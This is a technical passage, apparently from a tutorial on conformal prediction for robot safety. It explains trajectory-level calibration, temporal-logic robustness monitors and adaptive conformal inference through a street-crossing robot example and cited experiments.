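The saving depends on the tail of the errors and on how much the misses overlap. The table uses the three error distributions from the union-bound example, each the same at all 60 steps and with a single-step radius of 0.40 m. It gives the radius that covers the whole crossing with probability 95%, ignoring random variation from a finite calibration set. The first three columns of radii are for the maximum score with equal weights.

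| Tail of the errors | Same error throughout the crossing | New error every 20 steps | Independent at every step | Union bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal in each direction | 0.40 m | 0.47 m | 0.61 m | 0.62 m |
| Exponential | 0.40 m | 0.54 m | 0.94 m | 0.95 m |
| Falling as 1/r² | 0.40 m | 0.69 m | 3.06 m | 3.10 m |

Using one score for the whole trajectory saves almost nothing when errors are independent. When errors persist from step to step, it saves the difference between a moderate quantile and an extreme one, about 0.2 m for a normal tail and 2.7 m for the longest tail in the table.

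### Choosing the weights

Coverage holds for any positive weights fixed in advance, so the choice of weights affects only the size of the regions. Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling all of them doubles C and leaves every radius unchanged. Statisticians face the same problem when they draw bands around entire curves. *The Importance of Being a Band* (2021) divides the error at each point by a "modulation function", which is 1/w_t in our notation. In a simulation without modulation, coverage varied widely along the curve. Dividing by the standard deviation brought it close to 0.98 everywhere. *Conformal Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Data* (2021) extends the score to several curves at once, which in robotics could be the position and speed of a vehicle.

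When the predictor makes all its forecasts at time zero, equal weights make the prediction regions for early steps larger than necessary. Errors grow with the length of the forecast, so the largest error in nearly every trajectory occurs in the last few steps, and these late errors determine the radius used at every step. For a robot that replans at every step, all the relevant forecasts are one step ahead, so equal weights may be good enough.

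A simple remedy is to divide each error by the largest error seen at that step in a separate set of recordings, as Lindemann and colleagues describe in the 2025 version of their survey, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*. If those largest errors were 0.3 m at step 10 and 0.9 m at step 30, and calibration gave C = 0.8, the radii would be 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 m and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 m. This takes one pass through the data, but a single unusually large error can inflate the radius at its step.

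Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, choose the weights by optimisation instead. With M separate trajectories, they solve

minimise, over w_1, …, w_T: the (1 − δ) quantile of S^(1), …, S^(M)

subject to: S^(i) = max over t of w_tR_t^(i) for every trajectory i; w_1 + … + w_T = 1; w_t ≥ 0 for every t.

Without the condition that the weights sum to one, the solver could set them all to zero. Even one zero weight would make the radius at that step infinite, but no optimal solution contains one if all recorded errors are positive. Raising a zero weight slightly would let the other weights fall while the sum stays at one, which would lower the quantile.

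Neither the maximum nor the quantile is a linear function, so the problem needs rewriting before a standard solver can handle it. The quantile is the solution of a small linear program that penalises scores above a candidate value at the rate 1 − δ and scores below it at the rate δ. Cleaveland and colleagues replace this program with its optimality conditions, some of which are complementarity constraints, which require one of two non-negative variables to be zero. An exact encoding of the maximum also needs a yes-or-no variable for every step of every trajectory. They show that these variables are unnecessary and that it is enough to require S^(i) ≥ w_tR_t^(i) at every step. If the solver returns an S^(i) above the true maximum, lowering it to the maximum cannot raise the quantile, so the best attainable value stays the same. In their pedestrian experiment, removing the yes-or-no variables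 reduced the average solution time from 0.525 to 0.207 seconds.

The objective has a side effect that is easy to miss. The radius at step t is r_t = C/w_t, and the weights sum to one, so

C = 1/(1/r_1 + … + 1/r_T).

Minimising C therefore minimises the harmonic mean of the radii, which depends mostly on the small ones. With two steps, radii of 0.6 m and 2 m give a lower C (0.46) than two radii of 1 m (0.50), although they have a larger sum (2.6 m rather than 2 m). If both pairs cover enough of the recordings, the optimisation selects the uneven pair. This choice suits forecasts with small early errors and large late ones, but it can produce needlessly uneven regions when all steps are about equally hard to predict.

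Pang and Margellos (2025), in *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error*, minimise the sum of the radii directly. Their score is the largest value of R_t − r_t over all steps t, where r_t is an offset in metres, and the final radius at step t is r_t + C. A mixed-integer program finds the offsets by choosing which of the separate trajectories the regions should contain and minimising the total radius. In four case studies, the regions were 14% to 17% smaller than those of the best earlier method tested, and the optimisation ran 14 to 78,622 times as fast.

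### Why the weights need their own data

Using the calibration crossings to choose the weights breaks exchangeability, because swapping the new crossing with a recorded one would change the weights. The same problem arises when the calibration crossings are used to choose the shares of the failure budget.

Using the same crossings to calibrate and to find the largest error at each step can push coverage far below the claimed level. Suppose the engineers have only 20 crossings and use them all for both. At every step, some crossing has the largest error, so its normalised error there is 1. For δ = 0.05, C is the largest of the 20 scores, which is 1, so the radius at each step is the largest recorded error. If errors are independent between steps, a new crossing stays within the radius at all 60 steps with probability (20/21)^60, or about 5%, instead of the 95% the engineers would have claimed.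 With 1,000 crossings, the same mistake would give about 94%.

The engineers could set aside 100 of their 1,000 crossings for the weights and calibrate on the other 900, taking the 856th smallest score. Lindemann and colleagues point out that the weights can instead come from the data that trained the predictor, so the engineers may be able to calibrate on all 1,000. Errors on training data tend to be too small, but C corrects for this if they are too small by the same factor at every step. If the factor varies across steps, the regions are less efficient but keep their coverage.

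Lützow, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction*, avoid the split by choosing and calibrating several region parameters on the same data. They report less variation in coverage between calibration sets than with methods that split. However, the guarantee weakens as the number of parameters grows. Under convexity conditions, one version of their method bounds the average miss probability by q(ρ + 1)/(K + 1), where q is the number of parameters and ρ is the number of rounds in which the method discards difficult recordings. With a free radius for each of the 60 steps, even ρ = 0 gives a bound of 60/1,001, or about 0.06, and reaching 0.05 takes 1,199 crossings, the same number as with the union bound. If the engineers instead make the radius a linear function of time, a + b·t, there are only two parameters and 39 crossings are enough.

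### Measured coverage

Three experiments compared the weighted maximum with the union bound at a target of 0.95. ORCA is the crowd simulator from Lindemann and colleagues' first planning experiment. In the F-16 experiment, a simulated fighter jet manoeuvred to avoid the ground while a neural network predicted its altitude over the next 2.5 seconds.

| Experiment | Steps | Trajectories for weights / calibration / testing | Union bound | Weighted maximum |
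|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA, Cleaveland and colleagues | 20 | 50 / 596 / 645 | 0.9945 | 0.9558 |
| F-16, Cleaveland and colleagues | 25 | 100 to 400 / 600 to 900 / 900 | 0.993 | 0.953 |
| ORCA, Lindemann and colleagues | 20 | 50 / 596 / 500 | 0.994 | 0.946 |

The first two rows are averages over 100 random trials and the last over 500. Coverage far above the target means the regions are larger than necessary. The weighted maximum gave smaller regions in all three experiments, with a greater relative improvement for the pedestrians than for the jet. Cleaveland and colleagues suspected that the pedestrian errors had longer tails, and then found that the 1 − δ and 1 − δ/T quantiles of the errors were much further apart for the pedestrians.

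Overlap between misses at different steps also contributed. In the survey's experiment, the union bound selected the largest of 596 errors at each step, which a new error exceeds with probability 1/597. If misses at the 20 steps never overlapped, 3.4% of trajectories would have contained a miss, but the measured figure was 0.6%.

The survey also compared the two ways of finding weights, and normalising by the largest error and optimising both gave coverage of 0.946. This is slightly below the target, although 596 calibration trajectories should give 568/597, or 0.951, on average. Over 500 independent experiments, chance would rarely move the average by even 0.002. The experiments may have shared test trajectories, in which case one unrepresentative test set could have lowered the whole average. The optimised regions were somewhat smaller, but the optimisation took 0.083 seconds instead of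 0.00016.

In the F-16 experiment, using more trajectories to set the weights made the regions slightly smaller but left fewer for calibration. The standard deviation of coverage between trials rose from 0.0077 with 100 trajectories for the weights to 0.0095 with 400.

Calibrating each step separately can leave coverage of the whole trajectory well below target. *TRACE-CRC* (2026) tested this outside robotics, predicting the state of a radio channel several steps ahead. With a target of 90%, regions calibrated separately for each step covered the whole trajectory only 71% of the time, while the paper's trajectory-level method reached 93.3%.

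### Kalman filters and learned dynamics

A Kalman filter estimates the state of a system from noisy measurements and computes a covariance matrix for its uncertainty. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein, 2026) uses this covariance to scale the distance between the estimated and true states. In its simplest method, a trajectory's score is the largest scaled distance. The scaling varies with the measurements, so regions can be small in an easy episode and large in a difficult one. The coverage proof still holds because the same rule produces every trajectory's score.

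Calibration greatly improved coverage when the filter's model was wrong. In one simulation, the filter assumed that the state stayed constant on average, but the true state followed a sine function. The filter's nominal 95% intervals missed 91% of the states. After calibration with the maximum score, only 4.8% of the 100-step trajectories contained a miss.

The same study tested the union bound with a data set of 10,000 trajectories instead of 1,000, because the bound needs at least 1,999 for calibration. The union bound's intervals were about 6% wider than those of the maximum score when the noise was normal, and about 10% wider when it followed a Laplace distribution, which has longer tails. In the two nonlinear simulations, the widths were almost equal. The union bound can therefore be nearly as good when there is plenty of data and the tails are moderate.

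Weisman and colleagues also found that optimised weights made the regions wider. In the simplest simulation, the average width relative to a common baseline was 1.35 with optimised weights and 0.98 with equal weights. They attribute this to setting aside 10% of the data for the weights. The harmonic-mean objective probably contributed, since the optimisation had to find 100 weights from about 100 trajectories in a system where all steps were similar. But the comparison looks uneven, because a correctly calibrated score leaves about 5% of trajectories with a miss whatever the weights are, and the optimised version left only 0.37%. Its threshold was evidently too strict, which would widen the intervals by itself.

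In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) apply the score to a controller whose physical system is unknown. They train a neural network to imitate the system and predict where the controller will take it from a given starting state. The regions around these predictions show which states the real system could reach at each step. If none of those states is unsafe, the starting state passes the check. They used 900 trajectories for calibration and 100 for the weights, allowed a failure probability of 0.1, and checked 2,000 new starting states. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, their training method produced controllers with a high guaranteed probability of safety for at least 50 steps, while the competing controllers had no useful guarantee beyond 20.

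The theorem multiplies the share of starting states that pass by 1 − δ. This assumes that the regions hold with probability 1 − δ from every starting state, but conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states, so misses could be concentrated among the states that pass. Subtracting δ from the share instead fixes this. With δ = 0.1, and ignoring the allowance for sampling error, a pass rate of 97% then supports a claim of 87% instead of 87.3%, and a pass rate of 50% supports 40% instead of 45%.

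In most of their tests, the weighted maximum and the union bound gave nearly the same result, and in one with a simulated drone the union bound did better. Ma and colleagues attribute the similarity to the best weights often being almost equal, which they treat as equivalent to the union bound. But equal weights alone do not make the methods agree. In the table of radii above, which assumes equal weights, they agree only when misses rarely overlap. Short tails would also bring them close. In the drone test, minimising C does not account for which steps bring the drone near an obstacle, so the optimised weights may have enlarged the regions where space was tightest.

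### Propagating a one-step bound

In *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction*, Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka (2026) argue that the maximum score is too conservative and build a region for several steps from a single-step error bound. They draw calibration states independently from the system's invariant measure, a distribution of states that the dynamics leave unchanged. Calibration gives a bound q that the one-step error exceeds with probability at most α at any given time.

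Suppose the predictor then runs on its own output, and that moving its input by one unit moves its prediction by at most L units. An existing error grows by at most a factor L at each step, and the step adds a new error of its own. If all new errors are at most q, the total error after j steps is at most

q(1 + L + L² + … + L^(j−1)).

By the union bound, this holds at all of the first k steps with probability at least 1 − kα.

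In the five-step experiment, the average radius was 0.386 with the propagated bound and 3.014 with the maximum score. These radii are not directly comparable because the two methods had different coverage targets. With α = 0.025, the propagated bound guarantees coverage of 0.875 over five steps, and its measured coverage was 0.891. The maximum score was calibrated for 0.975 and achieved it. It also had no weights, so the first step received the same radius as the fifth.

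The test system magnified the effect of the different targets. It receives a shock of size 3 on 2.2% of its steps, while the other noise never exceeds 0.02. Two shocks cannot occur within five steps, so 11% of the five-step runs contain one. The propagated bound missed 10.9% of runs, which suggests that it missed the runs with shocks and covered nearly all the others. A method that aims to cover 97.5% of runs must cover most of the runs with shocks too.

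The advantage should disappear if both methods use the same target. Setting the weights from the propagated radii and calibrating the maximum score at 0.875 would give regions no larger than the ones those radii define, apart from sampling error, because the same argument applies to any set of radii. The experiment is therefore evidence against an unweighted maximum with a stricter target, not against the weighted score.

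Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues' method needs only pairs of consecutive states, not recordings of whole episodes. This makes it practical over short horizons or when L is below 1. For a 60-step forecast, the last radius would be about 10 times the one-step bound with L = 0.9, 60 times with L = 1 and about 3,000 times with L = 1.1. The method also assumes that the system has settled into a steady pattern, which is hard to defend for a robot that starts on one kerb and stops on the other.

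## Calibrating the robustness of a temporal-logic specification

The methods so far bound prediction errors and rely on the planner to turn those bounds into safety. Engineers can also calibrate the safety requirement itself. If a single number measures how well a crossing met the requirement, it can be the crossing's score, and the ranking argument applies directly. This number usually comes from signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time.

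### Two specifications and their scores

An STL formula starts from predicates, which are conditions on a single time step of the form h(z_t) ≥ 0, where z_t is the state of the robot and its surroundings. It combines them with "and", "or" and "not", and with temporal operators such as "always" (G) and "eventually" (F). Let d_t be the distance from the robot to the nearest pedestrian, p_t the distance the robot has covered from the near kerb, and W the width of the street. The engineers might require two things:

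- Always keep 0.5 m away: G_[1,60] (d_t − 0.5 ≥ 0).
- Reach the far kerb within 60 steps: F_[1,60] (p_t − W ≥ 0).

Without the second requirement, a robot that never left the kerb would pass.

The robustness score ρ measures by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates a formula. Its rules follow the structure of the formula.

| Formula | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| h(z_t) ≥ 0 | h(z_t) |
| not φ | minus the score of φ |
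| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two scores |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two scores |
| always φ | the smallest score of φ over the interval |
| eventually φ | the largest score of φ over the interval |

Another operator expresses "φ until ψ". For each step at which ψ could take over, the rule takes the smaller of ψ's score at that step and φ's lowest score before it. The result is the largest of these values.

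A positive score means that the trajectory satisfies the formula, and a negative score means that it does not. A score of exactly zero can go either way. Here is a shortened crossing of a street 4 m wide, with all values in metres:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d_t | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| d_t − 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| p_t | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
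| p_t − 4 | −4.0 | −3.2 | −2.4 | −1.6 | −0.7 | 0.2 |

The "always" requirement scores 0.4, the minimum of the third row, so every distance could have been almost 0.4 m shorter without a violation. The "eventually" requirement scores 0.2, the maximum of the last row. Joined by "and", the two requirements score 0.2.

### Verifying a controller before deployment

Before deployment, engineers can run the complete system, including its sensors and planner, through K episodes and compute the robustness score ρ of each run. Lindemann and colleagues' survey uses −ρ as the nonconformity score, so the calibrated bound ρ* is the k-th smallest robustness score, where k is (K + 1)δ rounded down. For 1,000 crossings and δ = 0.05, ρ* is the 50th smallest score. The next crossing then scores at least ρ* with probability at least 95%. If ρ* for the "always" requirement is 0.12 m, the robot will stay at least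 0.62 m from everyone throughout the crossing with that probability.

If ρ* is positive, the engineers can claim that the next crossing satisfies the specification with probability at least 1 − δ. Whether it is positive depends only on how many runs failed. With 1,000 crossings, ρ* is positive if at most 49 score zero or less. The sizes of the other scores affect only the margin.

This method needs runs of the robot under its own planner, so recordings of pedestrians without the robot are not enough. In return, the scores account for everything that happened in the run, such as steps at which the planner had to violate its constraints. If the engineers change the planner, they need new runs.

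Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a neural network that balances a pole on a cart. The specification required the pole to stay within 0.2 radians of upright and the cart within 4.5 units of the centre for 228 steps. In 500 experiments with a target of 95%, coverage was 0.950 with 100 calibration runs, 0.956 with 300 and 0.952 with 500. The guaranteed robustness averaged about 0.113 in all three cases, so with probability 95% the pole stays within 0.087 radians and the cart within 4.387 units. The guarantee for the cart is weak because the same margin applies to both conditions, and the pole's angle has the smaller scale. Dividing each condition's margin by its limit before taking the minimum would balance them better.

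The simplest case is a test without failures. The exact guarantee concerns a joint event:

P(all K rollouts are safe and the next one fails) ≤ 1/(K + 1).

Because the episodes are exchangeable, each of the K + 1 episodes is equally likely to be the only failure. At most one can be, so the probability that the new episode is the only failure is at most 1/(K + 1). For 1,000 crossings, this bound is about 0.001.

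After a robot has made 1,000 safe crossings, its probability of failing the next one can still exceed 0.001. If crossings are independent and the robot fails in 1% of them, its risk on the next crossing is 1% regardless of its record. Such a robot completes 1,000 crossings without a failure only about four times in 100,000. The bound limits how often a test will pass a robot that then fails, but it doesn't guarantee a failure rate for a robot that has passed.

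The survey also suggests estimating the failure probability as the smallest δ that the runs support. With f failures in K runs, the estimate is (f + 1)/(K + 1). On average, this is at least the true failure probability, but the estimate from a single test can be too low. If the true failure rate is 0.003, about 5% of tests with 1,000 crossings will show no failures, and the estimate will be 0.001. A claim about the failure rate of one particular robot therefore needs a confidence bound.

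Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, derive such bounds for the probability of failure and for several measures of a run's cost. Because they reduce each run to one number, the bounds do not depend on how complicated the robot is. The bounds require independent runs and a simulator that matches reality exactly, though the paper also gives corrections for a bounded mismatch. Repeated runs on a physical robot can replace the simulator.

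They warn that engineers who choose the best of several controllers need a further correction, and demonstrate this with a simulated robot hand. Suppose a training run leaves 200 saved versions of a controller, each with a 10% failure rate, and the engineers test each version in 40 independent runs. A given version passes all 40 with probability 0.015, but at least one of the 200 does so with probability 0.95. If the engineers deploy that version, it has a 10% chance of failing its next run. The probability that a version passes all 40 runs and then fails when deployed is therefore 0.095, nearly four times the bound of 1/41 for a single controller. Testing the chosen version in new runs would restore the bound.

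### Predicting the outcome of a crossing under way

An offline certificate covers crossings in general. During a particular crossing, the robot has already observed how the pedestrians are moving, which may allow a more specific guarantee. Checking a specification while the system operates is called runtime verification. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) proposes two methods, both of which use a predictor to estimate the rest of the trajectory from the part observed so far.

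The direct method calibrates the predicted robustness. At step t, it joins the observed states to the predicted ones and computes the robustness ρ̂ of the completed trajectory. It does the same for each calibration crossing, where the true robustness ρ is known, and uses the score

R = ρ̂ − ρ.

Let C be the usual quantile of these scores. The monitor declares the crossing safe if ρ̂ > C. If it does so and R ≤ C, the true robustness is at least ρ̂ − C, which is positive.

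Suppose C is 0.35 m for the "always" requirement. A predicted robustness of 0.60 m exceeds C by 0.25 m, so the monitor clears the crossing. At 0.30 m, which is below C, the monitor gives no verdict, but this doesn't mean it predicts a violation. The score is large only when the prediction is too optimistic, and it is negative if the pedestrian ends up further away than predicted.

The indirect method first builds a region around the predicted state at each remaining step, so that with probability at least 1 − δ, every region contains the true state at its step. It then replaces each predicate's value with its worst value within the region and applies the same minimum and maximum rules. If the worst-case robustness is positive, the monitor approves the crossing.

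Suppose the distances in the six-step table are predictions and the robot follows its plan exactly. If the pedestrian's region has a radius of 0.10 m at step 1 and grows by 0.05 m per step, the worst-case values of d_t − 0.5 are 3.50, 1.95, 0.60, 0.15, 1.00 and 2.15. The minimum is 0.15, so the monitor clears the "always" requirement, and the engineers can see that step 4 is the critical one.

The formula must not contain negations, because changing a score's sign turns a lower bound into an upper bound. Engineers can rewrite any STL formula without negations, so this doesn't limit what they can specify. Lindemann and colleagues again use a Lipschitz constant of 1 for a minimum distance, which is correct if only one of the two positions is uncertain. If the radius bounds the combined Euclidean error of the robot's and the pedestrian's positions, the constant is √2, because both positions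 can move towards each other.

An "eventually" requirement can need less than trajectory-level coverage. To show that the robot reaches the far kerb in time, engineers can check that every position in its region at step 60 lies beyond the kerb. Per-step coverage at that step is enough, provided that they chose the step in advance.

### Comparing the two methods

The original indirect method used the union bound to construct its regions. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the union bound with one maximum score per trajectory, and also corrects for a bounded shift between calibration and deployment. One version of its method uses errors in the states, while the other uses errors in the predicates so it doesn't have to search each region for the worst case.

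The table compares the methods for a robot that has completed 20 of its 60 steps, with δ = 0.05.

| | Direct | Indirect, union bound | Indirect, one maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossings needed for a finite bound | 19 | 799 | 19 |
| A new specification requires | recalibration | no recalibration | no recalibration if the scores cover its predicates |
| Two specifications checked separately | failure probabilities add up | both hold when the regions hold | both hold when the bounds hold |
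| Information besides the verdict | one margin | a margin for each predicate and step | a margin for each predicate and step |

None of the methods has to retrain the predictor when the specification changes.

The direct method usually gives a tighter bound. If several numbers change by at most a, their minimum and maximum also change by at most a. Applying this through the whole formula gives

|ρ̂ − ρ| ≤ L × (largest prediction error in the crossing),

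where L is the largest Lipschitz constant of the predicates. So C in the direct method is never larger than the margin that a constant radius from the unweighted maximum score would require. But the direct method subtracts the same C in every crossing. If the robot's closest approach is one step away, where the prediction is accurate, an indirect method with a small radius at that step may clear a crossing that the direct method does not.

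The indirect method can explain a verdict, which is its advantage. Zhao and colleagues call a method interpretable if it gives lower bounds for every predicate at every future step that hold jointly with probability 1 − δ. A planner can use these bounds to see which pedestrian or time step causes a predicted violation. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025), which puts intervals directly on the robustness, acknowledges that such a monitor does not show what causes a predicted violation. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) computes the worst-case robustness over conformal regions and triggers a safety override if it is negative. The verdict holds with the stated probability only if the regions hold jointly over the whole prediction.

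Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, measured how much the order of calibration and combination matters. Their monitor uses small overhead images of a simulated robot among three pedestrians to infer whether a requirement held over the last few steps. One version predicts the current value of each predicate, calibrates it, and then combines the values across steps. Another trains a network to predict the combined scores and calibrates those. The table gives the margin each version subtracts from its predicted score for the requirement "always enough clearance in front", with 1,000 calibration episodes and a failure probability of 0.10 at a random time.

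| Steps covered by the requirement | Union bound | Calibrated before combining | Calibrated after combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.36 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 3.76 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 17 | 6.68 | 2.25 | 0.56 |

For two steps, calibrating first gives the smaller margin, probably because current values are easier to predict than combined scores. Over 17 steps, its margin has to cover the worst of 17 errors and is four times as large.

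### Results of the case studies

Lindemann and colleagues tested their methods in two simulators, with δ = 0.05 and 100 test trajectories in each. The first simulated an F-16 avoiding the ground, and the specification required the aircraft to stay above 750 m for the next 200 steps, or two seconds. The union bound allows each step a failure probability of 0.05/200 = 0.00025. With 5,680 calibration trajectories, the indirect method therefore used the largest of the 5,680 errors at every step.

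The second was a car in CARLA, the driving simulator from the planning experiment, making a long left turn under one of two learned controllers. "Stay in lane" limited the car's distance from the centre of the lane to 2.25 after the first ten seconds. "Return to centre" required that whenever this distance was 1.25 or more, it fall below 1.25 within five seconds and stay below for five seconds. Each controller had only 200 calibration trajectories, which was enough for only the direct method.

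| Test | Method | Trajectories with R ≤ C | Cleared but violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16, altitude | direct | 96 | 0 |
| F-16, altitude | indirect | – | 0 |
| Car, imitation learning, stay in lane | direct | 95 | 1 |
| Car, barrier function, stay in lane | direct | 95 | 0 |
| Car, imitation learning, return to centre | direct | 98 | 1 |
| Car, barrier function, return to centre | direct | 92 | 2 |

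The result of 92 is within the range expected by chance with 200 calibration and 100 test trajectories. For the F-16, the indirect method gave clearly looser lower bounds on robustness than the direct method.

The later survey repeated the comparison on an F-16 specification that also limited the aircraft's speed near the ground. It ran 500 experiments with 700 calibration trajectories each, and used a single maximum score for the indirect method instead of a union bound. The direct method's coverage was 0.934, slightly below the target of 0.95. The indirect method's coverage was still well above the target, because taking the worst case at every step is also conservative.

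This slack can help when test conditions differ from calibration conditions. In a small example, Zhao and colleagues calibrated at one noise level and tested at a higher one. Without a correction for the shift, the direct method fell short of its 80% target, while both indirect versions still met it.

### How often a cleared crossing fails

It is natural to read a safe verdict as "this crossing will violate the specification with probability at most 5%". The wording of Lindemann and colleagues' theorem invites this, since it says that the specification holds with probability at least 1 − δ if ρ̂ > C. But they note that their probabilities are unconditional, and ρ̂ varies from crossing to crossing. What the proof establishes is

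P(the monitor clears the episode and the episode violates the specification) ≤ δ.

If the monitor clears a share s of all episodes, the failure rate among the cleared episodes can be as high as δ/s. With δ = 0.05, this is 5.6% if the monitor clears 90% of episodes, 10% if it clears half, and 100% if it clears 5%.

Every crossing that the monitor clears can end in a violation even though the guarantee holds. Suppose the street is narrow, so the predicted robustness is usually 0.2 m. Errors in these crossings reach 0.3 m and C is close to that, so the monitor clears none of them. In 40 of every 1,000 crossings, a pedestrian is looking at her phone. The predictor gives a robustness of 2 m, as if she had stopped, but she walks into the robot's path. These 40 large scores barely affect C, because 49 of the 1,000 calibration scores can lie above it. The monitor therefore clears only the crossings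 with a distracted pedestrian, and all of them end in a violation. The guarantee still holds because they make up only 4% of all crossings.

The cause is the same in less extreme cases. A crossing can have a high predicted robustness because it is safe or because the predictor is too optimistic, and a monitor that selects crossings with high predictions selects both kinds.

Hoxha and colleagues report results on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. For one safety-critical requirement, the monitor based on the union bound cleared only 0.1% of time steps, and 24.1% of those verdicts were wrong, although the failure probability was set to 0.10. The 24.1% figure is imprecise because it comes from roughly 50 cleared steps. The guarantee still held, because it limits wrong verdicts as a share of all steps, and that share was only about 0.02%. For the same requirement, the version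 calibrated after combining cleared 32.6% of steps, and 8.6% of its verdicts were wrong.

Lindemann and colleagues' counts of cleared trajectories that violated the specification have the same limitation. Two such trajectories out of 100 would mean a failure rate among cleared trajectories of about 2% if the monitor had cleared nearly all 100, and 10% if it had cleared 20.

They also suggest searching for the smallest δ at which the monitor would clear the current episode. A result of 0.02 means that at most 2% of all crossings receive a value of 0.02 or less and then violate the specification. It does not justify reporting a 2% risk for this crossing.

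Engineers who want a failure rate for cleared crossings can calibrate on that group alone. They fix a threshold for the predicted robustness in advance, say 0.8 m, and keep only the calibration crossings above it. Suppose this shrinks the calibration set to 200 crossings. A new crossing above the threshold is exchangeable with these 200, so the offline method applies to the group. If at most nine of the 200 violated the specification, the engineers can clear every crossing above the threshold and claim 95% coverage for that group.

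### When the monitor gives a verdict at every step

The direct method's guarantee covers a verdict at one step fixed in advance. In the case studies, Lindemann and colleagues gave one verdict per trajectory, at step 230 for the F-16 and at step 190 or 273 for the car. A robot that checks its monitor at all 60 steps gets 60 verdicts, and the guarantee allows each one up to a 5% chance of clearing a crossing that ends in a violation.

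Suppose the robot violates the specification in 20% of crossings, and the monitor wrongly clears a different quarter of these at each of steps 10, 20, 30 and 40. At each step, wrongly cleared crossings are 5% of the total, so every verdict meets its guarantee. Yet every violating crossing receives a safe verdict at some step. If the robot commits to crossing at the first safe verdict, the monitor prevents none of the violations.

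When each verdict is about the whole crossing, the probability that the verdict is wrong at some step is at most 60δ and at most the overall violation rate. When each verdict is about a moving window, such as "safe for the next ten steps", the verdicts concern different events, and this probability has the same range as for per-step regions.

The remedy is again to calibrate the maximum. Each calibration crossing gets the score

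S = max over t of w_t(ρ̂_t − ρ_t),

where ρ̂_t is the robustness predicted at step t and ρ_t is the true robustness of whatever the verdict at that step is about. The monitor clears step t if ρ̂_t > C/w_t. With probability at least 1 − δ, none of its safe verdicts in the crossing is wrong, as long as the verdicts do not change how the robot behaves. The minimum is still 19 crossings, and the weights again need separate data.

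To measure the effect of this, Hoxha and colleagues calibrated their monitors both for a single random time in each episode and for all times together, with a failure probability of 0.10. The results below are for the two-step clearance requirement, which was in fact satisfied at essentially every step in both data sets.

| Data and monitor | Margin, random time | Margin, all times | Steps cleared, random time | Steps cleared, all times |
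|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated crossroad, calibrated before combining | 0.21 | 6.67 | 98.6% | 53.0% |
| Simulated crossroad, calibrated after combining | 0.33 | 5.78 | 98.9% | 54.2% |
| Waymo, calibrated before combining | 0.91 | 4.27 | 98.1% | 78.8% |
| Waymo, calibrated after combining | 0.81 | 5.96 | 98.1% | 70.7% |

At the crossroad, the margin of the first monitor grew by a factor of 32. At a random step, the error was below 0.21 about 90% of the time, but about one episode in ten contained a step with an error of 6.67 or more. The monitor was therefore accurate at most steps but badly wrong at a few, which a guarantee for a random step does not reveal. The larger margin was the same whether the requirement covered 2, 5 or 17 steps, because it was already based on the largest error in the episode.

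## Adaptive conformal inference and its long-run average

Every guarantee so far depends on recorded crossings that are exchangeable with the next one. A robot has no such guarantee if it starts work in winter with recordings made in summer, or if its own movements make pedestrians stop or swerve in ways the recordings do not contain. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), an online rule that Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, works without exchangeability. It resizes the region after every step, depending on whether the last region contained the truth. But it controls only the share of steps with a miss over a long run.

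### Ten steps of the rule

ACI replaces the fixed failure probability δ with a level δ_t that changes over time. The radius C_t is the 1 − δ_t quantile of past errors. Once the robot has seen where the pedestrian actually went, it computes the next level:

δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − miss_t).

Here miss_t is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is a positive learning rate that the engineers choose. A hit raises the level by γδ and a miss lowers it by γ(1 − δ), which is 19 times as much when δ is 0.05. A lower level means a larger region. The region is infinite when the level is below zero and empty when the level is above one.

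The table shows the rule with δ = 0.05, γ = 0.01 and a starting level of 0.05. The past errors have the same exponential tail as in the union-bound example, which gives a radius of 0.40 m at the 5% level. For simplicity, they stay fixed. At step 3, the pedestrian starts to turn back.

| Step | Level δ_t | Radius C_t | Error R_t | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0500 | 0.40 m | 0.21 m | hit |
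| 2 | 0.0505 | 0.40 m | 0.33 m | hit |
| 3 | 0.0510 | 0.40 m | 0.62 m | miss |
| 4 | 0.0415 | 0.42 m | 0.55 m | miss |
| 5 | 0.0320 | 0.46 m | 0.51 m | miss |
| 6 | 0.0225 | 0.51 m | 0.47 m | hit |
| 7 | 0.0230 | 0.50 m | 0.58 m | miss |
| 8 | 0.0135 | 0.57 m | 0.40 m | hit |
| 9 | 0.0140 | 0.57 m | 0.28 m | hit |
| 10 | 0.0145 | 0.57 m | 0.19 m | hit |

The level for step 11 is 0.0150. The rule widens the region only after a miss, and each miss adds only a few centimetres to the radius, so the pedestrian is outside her region four times in five steps. The level then needs 70 hits in a row to return to 0.05, which takes longer than a crossing.

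A higher learning rate would make the radius react faster but also swing more. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments. Engineers usually also recompute the quantiles from recent errors, which gives the radius a second way to adapt.

### Why the average comes out right

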